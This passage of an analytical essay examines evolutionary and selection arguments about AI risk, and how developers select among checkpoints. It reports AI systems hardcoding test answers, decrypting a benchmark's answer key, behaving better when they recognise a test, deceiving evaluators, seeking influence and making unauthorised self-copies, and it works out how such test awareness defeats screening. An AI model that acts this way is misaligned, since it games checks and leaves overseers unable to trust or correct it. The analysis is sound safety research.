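Direct reciprocity means helping someone who is likely to return the favour. Indirect reciprocity works through reputation, since people prefer to help those known to be helpful. Hendrycks replies that both protect humans only while humans have something to offer AIs. People cooperate with one another but rarely with ravens, and far more capable AIs might likewise have little to gain from cooperating with humans.

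Frozen systems complicate this reply. A system without memory can't recall who helped it last week, though it can follow a fixed rule such as "help those with a good record" if someone supplies the record. Hendrycks also accepts that reciprocity can be an inherited disposition and need not come from calculation. A frozen agent with a fixed disposition to help people would keep helping them even after doing so no longer benefited it. Cooperation would disappear only as less helpful agents replaced that agent. If its fixed disposition were instead to help people only when doing so benefited it, the same agent could stop cooperating as soon as circumstances changed.

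Kin selection favours helping relatives because they are likely to carry the same genes. Under Hamilton's rule, the standard condition, the helper's loss in reproductive success must be less than the relative's gain multiplied by their relatedness. Hendrycks states the inequality the wrong way round, but correcting it doesn't change his conclusion. Humans and AIs share almost no heritable information in the relevant sense, so kin selection would not favour AIs that make sacrifices for us. It would be more likely to favour AIs that help one another.

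That reply is especially strong for systems that never change. Two copies of a frozen model always have identical weights, so their relatedness is 1. If one copy gives up 3 units of computing time to save another copy 5, the weights they share gain 2 units overall. If their relatedness were 0.5, the benefit would count as only 2.5, less than the 3 units given up. Copies that learn separately may become less related in this way.

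Group selection favours groups whose members work well together, so it could favour teams of humans and AIs over less cooperative groups. Hendrycks argues that a mixed team will still lose to an all-AI team unless its human members add something. He also warns that competition between groups can make their members kind to one another and vicious to outsiders, as chimpanzee troops often are. None of this requires the AIs to learn, since companies could replace people with unchanging agents one job at a time.

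Another hope is that AIs will become more moral as they become better at reasoning. Hendrycks says this would protect us only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and AIs act on them. Freezing adds another obstacle, because a frozen system without memory might reach an admirable conclusion in one conversation but couldn't carry it into the next. Any lasting moral progress would have to come from models developers build later.

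Hendrycks also draws on the biologist John Maynard Smith's point that a population of altruists is unstable, because a selfish individual can exploit the others and spread. A population of frozen, altruistic AI systems would stay altruistic until someone released a selfish one, whereas if the systems could learn, any of them might become selfish.

### Influence-seeking without rival developers

In *What failure looks like*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) describes a related danger that could arise inside a single laboratory. Training a model searches through a huge number of policies, which are ways of turning what the model observes into what it does. The search keeps policies that score well, and developers deploy the result. Once models understand the world well enough, a policy that seeks influence will also score well, because scoring well is a way to gain influence.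 Developers then can't use performance alone to distinguish it from a policy that pursues what they wanted.

Christiano doesn't know how often training would find influence-seeking policies. It might find them often because many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, while the intended goal is a narrow target. But training modifies successful policies gradually, so a model might acquire roughly the right goal before it is sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to improve its score. If its grasp of the goal is still imperfect once it is that sophisticated, however, a little more influence-seeking could improve the score as much as a better grasp would. He considers it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time despite a serious effort to prevent it.

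This argument passes both tests applied to Hendrycks's. It doesn't need competing companies, because the policies compete during training. It also doesn't need learning after release, because an influence-seeking system could make itself useful, give sensible advice and take over a growing share of decisions while its weights stay fixed. It might turn on people only when they could no longer recover from a widespread failure of automated systems. Its values would seem to have changed suddenly, though it would be following the same strategy in new circumstances.

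The argument depends on a search that keeps whatever performs well. Christiano says the search could be gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's weights, or engineers tinkering with an automated company. Gradient descent counts as selection if the unit is the policy, and as change within a system before release if the unit is the whole model.

An annual survey of candour might detect the trend Hendrycks fears but entirely miss the one Christiano describes. If weaker side-constraints spread among AI systems, as Hendrycks fears, misconduct should become more common, and at least some of it should be visible. In Christiano's account, influence-seekers at first behave well, because seeming nice is the best way to gain influence when systems that seem nice are given more of it.

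The more recent *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a "deployment influence seeker", an AI that wants, as an end in itself, to be selected for use by developers, even if it has to give up reward during training. It resembles the fitness maximisers that Hendrycks predicts, except that it need not edit its own values.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current models routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing the expected answers to tests directly into their code, training on the test data and playing down problems. Redwood calls this misbehaviour somewhat incoherent but increasingly similar to fitness-seeking. It shows that training can produce systems that pursue good results in unintended ways, but not that those systems want to be deployed, because a model can cheat on a test without caring what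 happens to it afterwards.

### Competing code inside one AI

Hendrycks assumes that there will be many agents. *Deconfusing 'AI' and 'evolution'*, a forum post by Remmelt, argues that evolution would occur even if there were only one. It concerns a hypothetical fully autonomous AI that learns continually and maintains itself without human help, rather than the static neural networks that companies release today.

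The argument starts from the fact that hardware wears out, so the AI has to keep making replacement parts. Different parts store different code, a word Remmelt uses for any stable configuration, including the physical structure of a chip. Some variants of code will have effects that make them more likely to be copied, or make the parts that hold them more likely to be rebuilt. The AI therefore contains variation, retention and differences in fitness, so what appears to be a single system is a population. Selection would favour code whose effects keep the hardware going, even if those effects made the world unliveable for humans. Remmelt considers Hendrycks's claims roughly right but thinks they leave out this deeper process.

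This process is selection among pieces of code, but for the AI as a whole it is change within a single system. Removing competition between companies wouldn't stop it. Freezing the AI's software wouldn't entirely stop it either, because replacement parts would still differ physically. But an AI that had stopped learning would no longer be fully autonomous by Remmelt's definition.

The weak point is the step from some evolution to enough evolution to matter. A variant can have an advantage and still become less common if the AI's own checks remove enough of its copies. A sceptic therefore doesn't need the absurd assumption that not one of quadrillions of variants ever has an advantage above zero, which Remmelt says anyone who denies evolution must make. Suppose a variant copies itself 3% faster than its rivals in each cycle, while the checks find and remove 5% of its copies. Its numbers then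 shrink by about 2% per cycle relative to its rivals.

The argument also relies on selection having enough time to work. Remmelt quotes a calculation by Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on AI risk, that a gene with a 3% advantage would take an average of 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. If an AI replaced its hardware every five years, that would take more than 3,800 years. Remmelt replies that software can spread across existing hardware without waiting for new parts, and that no variant has a fixed advantage, because its effects depend on its surroundings. For example, the gene for sickle cell disease protects people where malaria is common and mostly harms them elsewhere.

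The dispute then depends on whether the AI could correct its own code faster than unwanted variants spread. In *Some mistakes in thinking about AGI evolution and control*, Remmelt (2025) doubts that it could, because a control program works only through digital processing, while evolution works through every physical interaction between the AI's parts and their environment. This gives good reason to expect some variants to escape correction, but it doesn't establish how quickly they would spread.

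## Does it matter that humans do the selecting?

Dog breeding meets Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, since dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. Hendrycks relies on conditions this broad, and in an appendix he sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection on the grounds that it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and his co-author, the philosopher Simon Friederich, reply that the difference matters a great deal for predicting which traits will spread. They argue that Hendrycks uses a broad meaning of "natural selection", which includes breeding, to show that AI systems evolve, then switches to a narrower meaning, blind selection, in which nobody chooses the outcome, to conclude that these systems will become selfish.

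Breeders have often killed aggressive dogs or kept them from mating, and many breeds are now meek and obedient. Other breeders selected for viciousness and produced fighting dogs. Both are selection in Lewontin's sense, so we can't predict selfishness from his conditions alone.

### Degrees of Darwinism

Boudry and Friederich take their framework from Godfrey-Smith, whose 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space". A population's position depends on several features, including how accurately offspring copy their parents, how smoothly fitness changes as traits change, and how much success depends on an individual's own traits rather than luck. Typical Darwinian evolution has a lot of variation, accurate but imperfect copying, and many small steps. Human empires are a marginal case because they grow at different rates without clearly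 reproducing. Most computer viruses are also marginal because they multiply but don't vary.

AI development is not a typical case of selection. Engineers replace whole designs at once, and companies borrow ideas from their rivals, which tangles the lines of descent. Most importantly, people who partly understand what they are doing decide which variants to build (directed variation) and which to keep (guided selection). Boudry and Friederich think guided selection matters more, because a breeder who waits for random mutations still decides which ones to keep.

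Human foresight can replace some of the selection that complex traits require in nature. Mutations in wild animals don't occur because they would be useful, so complex traits build up only as selection preserves the mutations that happen to help. An engineer can aim for a useful change from the start, and can abandon a profitable line of models because its successors look likely to be dangerous. Natural selection depends only on how well a variant does now.

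Selection remains in the Price equation when humans do the selecting, but their choices change the theory of *w*, the account of which systems will grow. Boudry and Friederich therefore offer a different forecast for the selection route, in which selfish systems grow more slowly than docile ones. The forecast's accuracy depends on how well people can recognise selfishness and how willing they are to act on it.

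### Breeding for docility

Biologists usually call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction. By that test, AI systems are thoroughly domesticated. GPT-5 exists because its developer decided to build a successor to GPT-4, not because GPT-4 copied itself and competed in the wild. House cats are less domesticated, because most choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to select against systems that show signs of selfishness, deceit or a hunger for power.

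AI systems are domesticated when people control which ones are copied. This doesn't make them safe, because the results depend on what those people want. An army that kept only its most lethal AI systems, for example, would also be domesticating them.

Competition between companies could still produce AI that none of them wanted. Boudry and Friederich respond to this concern with examples from two other risky industries. Airlines compete partly on safety. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed security failures at Pan Am, which led to expensive settlements and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power now causes few deaths per unit of energy compared with other sources, although some early critics expected competition to erode reactor safety. In both industries, customers, regulators or courts gave companies a financial reason to avoid danger.

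Boudry and Friederich concede that AI has far more uses than a reactor, which makes its ways of failing harder for regulators to list, and that engineers understand its inner workings much less well. They reply that breeders worked for millennia without knowing any genetics, although some of their potatoes turned out poisonous. But people notice when a potato poisons someone or an aircraft crashes. These precedents support their forecast best where people can see the harm and trace it to a product, and less for an assistant that gives slightly worse advice to millions of people who never find out.

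Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks about what would happen without human control. Animals that escape their breeders and choose their own mates "go feral". AI systems would go feral if they copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing power and money. If the copies also varied, many generations of this competition could produce systems that seek dominance and resist being switched off. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos imagined an extreme version in which millions of robots in a walled park battle for control of the factory that builds the winners' offspring.

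Boudry and Friederich add that intelligent systems outside human control might plan their own evolution, so selection still wouldn't be blind. This is little comfort to humans, because dogs are docile towards people only because their breeders wanted them to be. An AI choosing its successors might not select for that trait, however much foresight it had.

### When the trait affects control

Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry published *Evolvable AI* in *PNAS* in April 2026. Its abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, distinguishes breeder scenarios from ecosystem scenarios. In a breeder scenario, humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes.

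The three researchers argue that selfish replication in ecosystems reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even among very simple programs. One example is Tierra, a digital world where programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Nobody designs the programs to exploit one another, but parasites evolve, followed by parasites of those parasites.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry accepts the distinction and treats it as equivalent to his own between domesticated and feral AI. He later condensed the essay into a *PNAS* commentary, *Domesticated, not feral*, published in July 2026 with a reply from the three researchers. Both sides agree that the ecosystem scenario is dangerous, but they disagree about how near it is and how reassuring breeding is.

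Farmers have selected animals for traits such as milk yield and coat colour, which don't affect their control of the herd, but AI developers select for intelligence, which might affect their control of the AI. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, summarises the worry that although thousands of years of breeding made animals easier to control, breeding AI for intelligence will make it better at deceiving and escaping people.

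The Price equation makes the disagreement more exact. Let *x* be a system's capability and *z* how easily people can control it. Suppose no system changes after release, average growth is 1, and growth depends on both traits in a straight line, so that *w* = *a* + *b* × *x* + *c* × *z*. The selection term for controllability is then:

Cov(*w*, *z*) = *b* × Cov(*x*, *z*) + *c* × Var(*z*)

The first part is a side effect of choosing capable systems. The second comes from choosing controllable ones on purpose. For dairy cows, the covariance between milk yield and controllability is presumably close to zero, so the side effect is negligible. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect the covariance between capability and controllability in AI to be negative. If it is −0.3, the variance of controllability is 1, and *b* is 0.5, the side effect is −0.15. If *c* is 0.2, deliberate selection adds 0.20, so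 controllability rises by 0.05. If *c* is only 0.1, controllability falls by 0.05, even though every developer prefers the more controllable of two equally capable systems.

Boudry doubts that the side effect exists. He points out that programmers have selected chess computers for strength over several decades, and that machines that far surpass any grandmaster are no harder to control than their predecessors. He thinks a drive for self-preservation must come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

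The chess example is good evidence that skill doesn't bring a desire for power. It is weaker evidence about control, because a chess program can only choose moves. A system that writes code and manages accounts can use better planning to get around a restriction that obstructs its task, even if it doesn't want power. Boudry also cites the writer Will Rinehart's argument that newer models score better on tests of alignment, meaning how well they do what people intend. If those tests measure controllability, deliberate selection and training currently outweigh any side effect that makes models harder to control.

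### A market that pays for the wrong thing

Humans can also set the rules of selection and get a result that none of them chose. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with groups of 20 agents answering arithmetic questions. All the agents ran on the same unchanging model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their standing instructions. They had no memory and received no feedback, and nobody told them how the market worked.

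Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 per answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 for a wrong answer. The other ignored errors and charged one unit for each token, or fragment of text, that the agent wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one that received a reworded copy of the instructions from one of the five most profitable survivors. The initial agents lost a little over 200 units a round on average in each market, so both groups risked bankruptcy from the start.

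Over 25 rounds, accuracy in the market with fines rose from 37% to 94%. In the market that charged for text, the average answer shrank from 309 tokens to 160, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. The successful instructions there included "You are a silent calculator". Agents that wrote out their working got more answers right (the correlation between length and accuracy was 0.82), so charging for length also selected against accuracy. This is the side effect described by the equation, in which selecting for capability can reduce control.

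Rewording the instructions does not explain why accuracy fell when text was charged for. In a third group, Pilgrim and colleagues removed agents at random, and accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, although with ten runs per group this rise could have been due to chance.

Boudry could fairly object that no real customer would keep paying for arithmetic that was wrong nine times out of ten. Humans set the market's rules, but nobody checked the answers. This is close to what Darwin called "unconscious" selection, in which people favour certain animals and change the breed without meaning to. Boudry and Friederich recount that he distinguished it from "methodical" selection, in which a breeder works towards a goal. Their reassurance depends on methodical selection. A company that switches to whichever agent costs least may be practising unconscious selection, especially if checking the work would cost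 more than the agent does.

### Many breeders with different aims

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, modify and pass on. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry object that Boudry and Friederich assume central control. They compare the spread of these models to ecology rather than husbandry, because hobbyists, users and competitors all shape which versions spread.

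Boudry replies that domestication has usually been decentralised too. Thousands of farmers and dog owners made separate choices, often without much thought, and medieval wheat had no central breeding programme. He adds that varied aims should make AI systems less likely to converge on a single type, selfish or otherwise, just as different owners produced very different dogs.

He is right that many selectors can still be human selectors, but their effects on a trait cancel only if they disagree about that trait. If half of users favour models that often refuse requests and half avoid them, there may be little overall selection for or against refusal. But if users want models for a thousand different purposes and nearly all find refusals annoying, refusal will become rarer across the population. Similarly, dog breeds differ enormously in size and shape, but most owners wanted a dog that wouldn't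 bite them.

Another objection is that selection can continue after a company releases a docile model. Social platforms may favour versions that hold people's attention or evade content filters, while attackers favour versions that are good at attacking. Later rounds of selection could therefore restore traits that the developer had removed. Boudry accepts these facts but says that people are breeding the systems for their own purposes, as tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive. In his view, calling the software selfish would be like saying that a poodle's genes manipulate humans by making the poodle fluffy.

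The reply that humans do the selecting identifies who is to blame, which is useful to a regulator that could fine the company responsible. But selection can still make harmful dispositions more common, whether or not anyone intends it. The reply does show that selfishness doesn't follow from Lewontin's conditions. It answers the general concern about selection only if the humans also select well.

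### Judging systems by their behaviour

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that as AI systems become more complex, developers will have to judge them "phenotypically", by what they do, because nobody will understand how they work inside. Tests of behaviour are poor at finding rare but catastrophic failures, so human selection may not eliminate the systems prone to them. The three also argue that the trade-off between usefulness and controllability makes this problem worse.

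In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry grants that this is probably true and carries some risk, but answers that breeders have always judged animals by their outward traits and had no alternative until genetic engineering.

However, a rare fault can do harm on a larger scale in an AI model than in a dog. A dog with a rare vicious streak can hurt only the people it meets, while every copy of a frozen model has the same fault from the day of its release. Suppose a model does something disastrous in one conversation in a million. A developer who runs 10,000 test conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing it. If the model then handles a billion conversations, it will happen about a thousand times.

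Imperfect tests also weaken deliberate selection. When developers choose by test score, the term *c* × Var(*z*) in the equation above is replaced by *c* times the covariance between the score and real controllability. If that covariance is 0.5 and *c* is 0.2, the new term is only 0.10, which doesn't make up for the side effect of −0.15, so controllability now falls even though developers care about it as much as before.

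A system that can influence its own evaluation creates a further difficulty. Harris's model of self-designing AI is a pure breeder scenario, because humans allocate all the computing power. Harris shows that if fitness is the sum of genuine usefulness and success at deceiving the evaluators, evolution favours both. For example, an evaluator might compare an honest successor worth 0.80 with one worth 0.75 that can make itself look 0.10 better. The second appears to be worth 0.85 and gets the resources. Full human control over copying does not prevent this, because the system deceives the humans who exercise that control.

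Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective measures, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of human judgement. That would reduce the advantage of deception. But an objective measure can leave out something people care about. The number of tokens in an answer is objective, and accuracy collapsed in the market that charged by the token. Harris also finds that if there is no limit to how much harm a system can do, the outcome for humans can be catastrophic even when fitness reaches its maximum. A system can score well on average and still cause a rare disaster that outweighs all the good.

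### Whether observed deception counts as selfish

In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry say that language models already show skill at deception, and that hidden triggers for bad behaviour can survive ordinary safety measures. Boudry thinks it is premature to call this deception, because language models learn from human writing, which contains many examples of lying. When a tester puts a model in a story about a rogue AI, the model continues the story, just as it would declare its love in a romance.

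The paper responds that the origin of deception doesn't matter much. Whether deception evolved or emerged from training, it gives an AI system leverage over people, especially if the system can also act in the world. The system could use that leverage to gain new abilities, including the ability to copy itself with variations, which would make an ecosystem scenario possible.

Boudry answers that deception needs a "locus of interest", something that stands to gain. A moth whose wings mimic something else doesn't intend to deceive, but the genes for the wing pattern spread because the mimicry works. He sees no such feedback for a deployed language model, since its propagation doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone.

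This answer is hard to reconcile with his case for domestication. He also says that AI companies respond to deceptive behaviour by retraining their models and selecting against it in later releases, so that deception lowers fitness. If being caught counts against a line of models, undetected deception can help it, because a model that hides a flaw during testing is more likely to reach the public and its developer is more likely to base the next model on it. This feedback acts across successive versions, much as it does across generations of moths, and its strength depends on how often developers catch the deception.

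Boudry and Friederich also object that the argument from deception is circular. An AI system that hides its selfishness in order to survive selection must already be selfish, so selection hasn't explained where the selfishness came from. This works against a story about a scheming agent, but it doesn't rule out a gradual process in which some models happen to behave a little better when tested than in use, and developers unknowingly keep those models. Like the Volkswagen cars that passed their emissions tests, these models wouldn't need any desire to be selected.

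Boudry and Friederich would still want evidence that such a tendency had built up over many generations without developers noticing and reversing it. That is a reasonable demand, and isolated examples of lying chatbots don't meet it.

Part of this disagreement is about what "selfish" means. Hendrycks calls deception selfish if it helps a system spread while harming others, whatever the deception's origin. Boudry and Friederich reserve the word for an agent that has its own survival as an unconditional goal. An unchanging assistant that wins users by concealing its mistakes is selfish by the first definition and probably not by the second, though its users get the same bad advice either way.

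Retraining also complicates the comparison with animals. A breeder who dislikes a dog's temperament can stop it from mating, but can't rewrite its genes and keep the dog. AI developers can do something similar to that rewriting when they retrain a model. When Boudry calls the improvement of successive models domestication at work, he combines choosing which models survive with changing what the next ones are like. Better alignment scores might come more from the changes than from the choosing. If so, they are weak evidence about whether market selection among finished models would favour docility.

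### Selected to please

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, reaches conclusions close to Boudry's in *The Resource Frame*, an essay he substantially revised in January 2026. He argues that people picture advanced AI as a creature, with a self to preserve and goals of its own, because every intelligence they know arose through biological evolution. He prefers to treat AI as a resource, a pool of capabilities that people can combine and direct.

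His argument depends on what gets selected. In nature, selection acts on whole organisms, which either survive to reproduce or don't, and every feature an organism has descends from organisms that kept themselves alive. In AI development, he says, selection acts on parameters (a model's weights), architectures (its overall design) and training procedures. Training keeps parameters that reduce errors on a task. Researchers keep architectures that learn efficiently and procedures that reliably yield useful systems. Selection doesn't target the system's own persistence at any of these levels.

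The identity of "the system" is also less clear than an animal's. A single product may call on dozens of specialised models for a few seconds each, with nothing lasting from one task to the next. Failed attempts are wasted in nature but not in training, because each adjustment of the weights starts from the last, even if the last produced a useless model.

Drexler has good grounds for saying that AI lacks the built-in drive to survive that animals have. He acknowledges that systems can act as though they had one after learning from text by and about people who want to live, a route he calls the "mimicry channel". He considers such behaviour easier to change than an animal's drives, because it depends on context and on developers' choices.

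The argument doesn't rule out selection between whole systems, since Drexler says that people deploy systems according to how well they serve human purposes. Survival isn't a "target" in biology either, yet selection acted on Spiegelman's strands of RNA, which had no goals. Drexler's point is therefore that this selection favours traits people find useful and pleasing.

That answer leads him to a different worry. Social media algorithms held people's attention, as their makers had selected them to do, and he holds the algorithms responsible for addiction and polarisation. AI systems that keep getting better at giving people what they appear to want could similarly weaken human judgement and independence. In this account, domestication causes the harm, without any system needing to be selfish or resist control. Docility doesn't prevent it, because even a perfectly obedient assistant can flatter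 its user into a terrible decision.

Drexler also argues that the burden of proof favours him. Those who think highly capable AI must become dangerously autonomous have to prove it for every possible design, he says, while he needs only one design that stays steerable. One such design would refute a claim about all designs, but Hendrycks makes a claim about which designs will prevail in competition. The existence of a safe design doesn't refute that if customers choose a cheaper or more independent one.

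### What would change their minds

Boudry and Friederich think the danger comes from selection in a feral population that copies itself. Boudry has said fairly clearly that it would count as evidence if deceptive systems outcompeted honest ones over many generations, passed on their deceptiveness, and succeeded partly because of it where they actually operate. Evidence of this in a commercial market would hurt his position most, since he already expects some AI to go feral eventually, by accident or through malice.

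Even then, he doesn't expect a catastrophe. Computer viruses and antivirus software have competed for decades without either side winning for good, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He thinks obedient AI systems would help hunt down the feral ones. An AI that improved itself too quickly for defenders to respond would be an exception, but he finds that very implausible.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see selection among systems as a danger in both of their scenarios. Change within a system matters to them mainly because a system that acquires deception or self-copying through training could start an uncontrolled population. In their reply they cite studies in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and others in which models exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies. They acknowledge that evolution didn't produce these abilities. Most computer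 viruses also copy themselves without evolving, so copying alone isn't enough to produce evolution.

In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) propose a way to tell how close a given system is. They would assess whether it can create new instances of itself, whether its instructions, memories or tools persist in later versions, how these come to vary, what determines which versions succeed, and how much access it has to the outside world. A chatbot with frozen weights and no tools would score low on most of these. An agent that rewrites its own instructions and rents its own servers would score high, even if a human had approved the first copy.

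Low scores across the systems in use should make Müller and his co-authors less worried about an ecosystem scenario. If tests that can detect rare failures show that more capable models are no harder to control, they should also worry less about breeding. They might still want strict rules, because they invoke the precautionary principle, saying that society should prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. By that standard, a reassuring study changes little unless it persuades the most worried experts. Boudry objects that precaution can also do harm, citing opposition to nuclear power and to Golden Rice, a crop engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency. But he endorses their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents.

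For Drexler, the danger comes from selecting for what pleases people, and training a model on their approval could produce the same result within one system. His argument suggests a decisive test, though he hasn't named one. If developers trained models only to perform tasks, without examples of people or characters trying to survive, and the models still protected themselves across many unrelated settings, it would be hard to maintain that self-protective drives don't arise by default.

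## How developers select among checkpoints and training runs

Much of the human selection among AI models happens before release, when developers compare many candidates and discard most of them. They usually do this in stages, first trying different mixes of training data on small, cheap models and carrying the best mixes forward. They then start full training runs with different settings, such as how much each kind of reward counts, and save checkpoints, which are snapshots of the model, during each run. Near the end, they may prepare several variants of one model with different final training or safeguards.

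Developers describe some of this process in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes taking snapshots at various points in training and making a "helpful only" version, which has no safeguards, to test for dangerous abilities.

### Why choosing a checkpoint is selection

Choosing among checkpoints is selection, even though training gave each one its values, because a checkpoint doesn't change once the developer has saved it. Suppose three checkpoints from one run score 70%, 78% and 74% for candour. If the run counts as one system, the rise from 70% to 78% is within-system change. The developer then releases the checkpoint that scored 78%. This changes none of the saved files, so the 4-point gain over the candidates' average of 74% comes from selection.

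The Price equation gives the same answer. Each of the three candidates starts with a third of the population. The released one triples its share, so its growth is 3, and the other two have a growth of 0. Mean growth is 1, and the covariance of growth and candour is the released model's score minus the average, or 78 − 74 = 4. With any number of candidates, choosing one shifts the average for a trait by that candidate's score minus the average of all the candidates.

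### How selection shifts traits that nobody measures

A developer who picks the candidate with the highest benchmark score gets a better model by comparing more candidates, but with diminishing returns. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 10 candidates is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2.

Any trait correlated with the benchmark moves too. Measure both in standard deviations, and let their correlation be *r*. A candidate's expected score for the unmeasured trait is then *r* times its benchmark score, so choosing the best candidate shifts the trait by:

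expected shift = *r* × (average benchmark score of the winner)

If candour has a correlation of −0.2 with benchmark score, picking the highest scorer of 100 candidates lowers candour by 0.5 standard deviations on average, because the top scorer is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean on the benchmark (0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5). Picking the best of 10 lowers it by 0.3 on average. The best of 100 still has about a 30% chance of being more candid than the typical candidate.

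Half a standard deviation might be a very small loss. If the candidates' candour scores have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, the expected loss is 2 points, which a developer could easily overlook. If the developer builds each new batch of candidates from the last winner, and the spread and correlation stay the same, ten releases would lower candour by 20 points. Two checkpoints saved an hour apart may be almost identical, so choosing between them hardly matters, but models trained on different data can differ much more.

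Choosing in stages makes selection stronger for the same number of candidates. For example, a developer might pick the best of 10 data mixes, then the best of 10 training runs using that mix, then the best of 10 final variants. If each stage contributes equally and independently to the variation in scores, the winner lies about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean of all possible combinations. Picking the best of 30 random combinations, the same number of candidates, would give about 2.0.

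Part of the lead held by the candidate with the highest benchmark score is luck. If chance accounts for half the variance in scores, the best of 100 candidates will on average keep only half its lead on a retest, scoring about 1.25 standard deviations above the mean. A high score can also come from cheating. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model recognised that it was taking BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, and decrypted the answers. A developer that ranked candidates by such scores could choose the one best at finding the answer key.

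If the developer can measure candour, giving it a small weight in selection can prevent the decline. When candour and benchmark score have a correlation of −0.2, the developer could rank candidates by their benchmark score plus a fifth of their candour score, both in standard deviations. The expected shift in candour is then zero, and the winner's average benchmark score falls only from 2.51 to 2.46. Preventing the decline in this example therefore takes only a small loss in benchmark score, but it requires that someone has thought to test for candour and that the test is accurate.

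### Screening for misaligned candidates

Developers can also use a test to reject candidates that pursue things nobody intended. Suppose 200 of 1,000 candidates are misaligned, and the test catches 90% of them but wrongly rejects 5% of the 800 good ones. Then 20 misaligned candidates and 760 good ones pass, so screening cuts the misaligned share from 20% to about 2.6%.

The result is much worse if misaligned candidates recognise the test and behave well until it is over. Under the table's assumptions, misaligned candidates that recognise the test always pass, and the test still catches 90% of the rest.

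| Misaligned candidates that recognise the test | Misaligned candidates that pass | Good candidates that pass | Misaligned share of those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 760 | 2.6% |
| Half | 110 | 760 | 12.6% |
| Four fifths | 164 | 760 | 17.7% |
| All | 200 | 760 | 20.8% |

If they all recognise it, screening is slightly worse than doing nothing, because the test rejects only good candidates.

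A second test helps a lot if the two tests fail independently. If no misaligned candidates recognise either test, only about 0.3% of the candidates that pass both are misaligned. But if half of the misaligned candidates recognise both tests, the share is 12.3%, barely better than with one test.

Some current models behave differently when told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum writer peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a staged task with a tempting shortcut. The model cheated in 34% of attempts. When peralice added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

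A drop of that size would make screening much harder. A developer who runs five attempts has about an 87% chance of exposing a model that cheats 34% of the time, but only a 30% chance if it cheats 7% of the time. At the lower rate, the developer would need 29 attempts to have the same 87% chance.

Recognition can also distort rankings. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of attempts on a benchmark of such staged tasks, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model. When peralice looked more closely, though, the two models seemed to lie, overclaim and exploit weak grading about equally often. A developer choosing between them by benchmark score would have favoured Fable 5.2 for an advantage that might not carry over to ordinary work.

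Anthropic looks for test awareness inside its models as well as in what they write. The company linked internal signs of awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. The figure was 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gives little indication of how, or how much, awareness changed the model's behaviour. The screening calculation needs that information because awareness does harm if it turns a failure into a pass, but not if the model would have made an equally good choice without it.

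### Rejecting a model is different from training it to pass

A developer whose candidate fails a misalignment test can discard it or train it until it passes. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (MacDermott, 2025) argues that only discarding preserves the test's value. In MacDermott's example, the developer has a list of training ideas, 90% of which produce misaligned models. The test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones.

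Of 100 models trained without using the test, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned ones would pass it. If the developer discards each model that fails and tries another idea until a model passes, that model therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned.

The developer could instead penalise failure during training. MacDermott assumes that a misaligned model that fails the test could pass after only a small change to its weights and still be misaligned. Training would probably make that change, so nearly every model would pass and only about 10% would be aligned. This 10% is a judgement about what training would do, whereas the 50% follows mathematically from the assumptions.

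MacDermott compares this to trying to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French. If you ask strangers to translate a sentence, the first to succeed probably speaks French. But if you put up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize, the first person to walk past can look up the translation and win without speaking French.

Discarding models is expensive. In the example, a model has an 18% chance of passing, so the developer would train 5.6 models on average to get one that passes. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a forum reply to MacDermott, uses a hypothetical cost of $10 billion per training run, which would make the average total about $56 billion. Discarding also can't compensate for a poor test and a poor list of ideas. MacDermott notes that if 1% of models are aligned, and they are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has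 a 2% chance of being aligned.

The reply also disputes the claim that training against a test is always a mistake. Its argument uses Bayes' rule in the form of odds:

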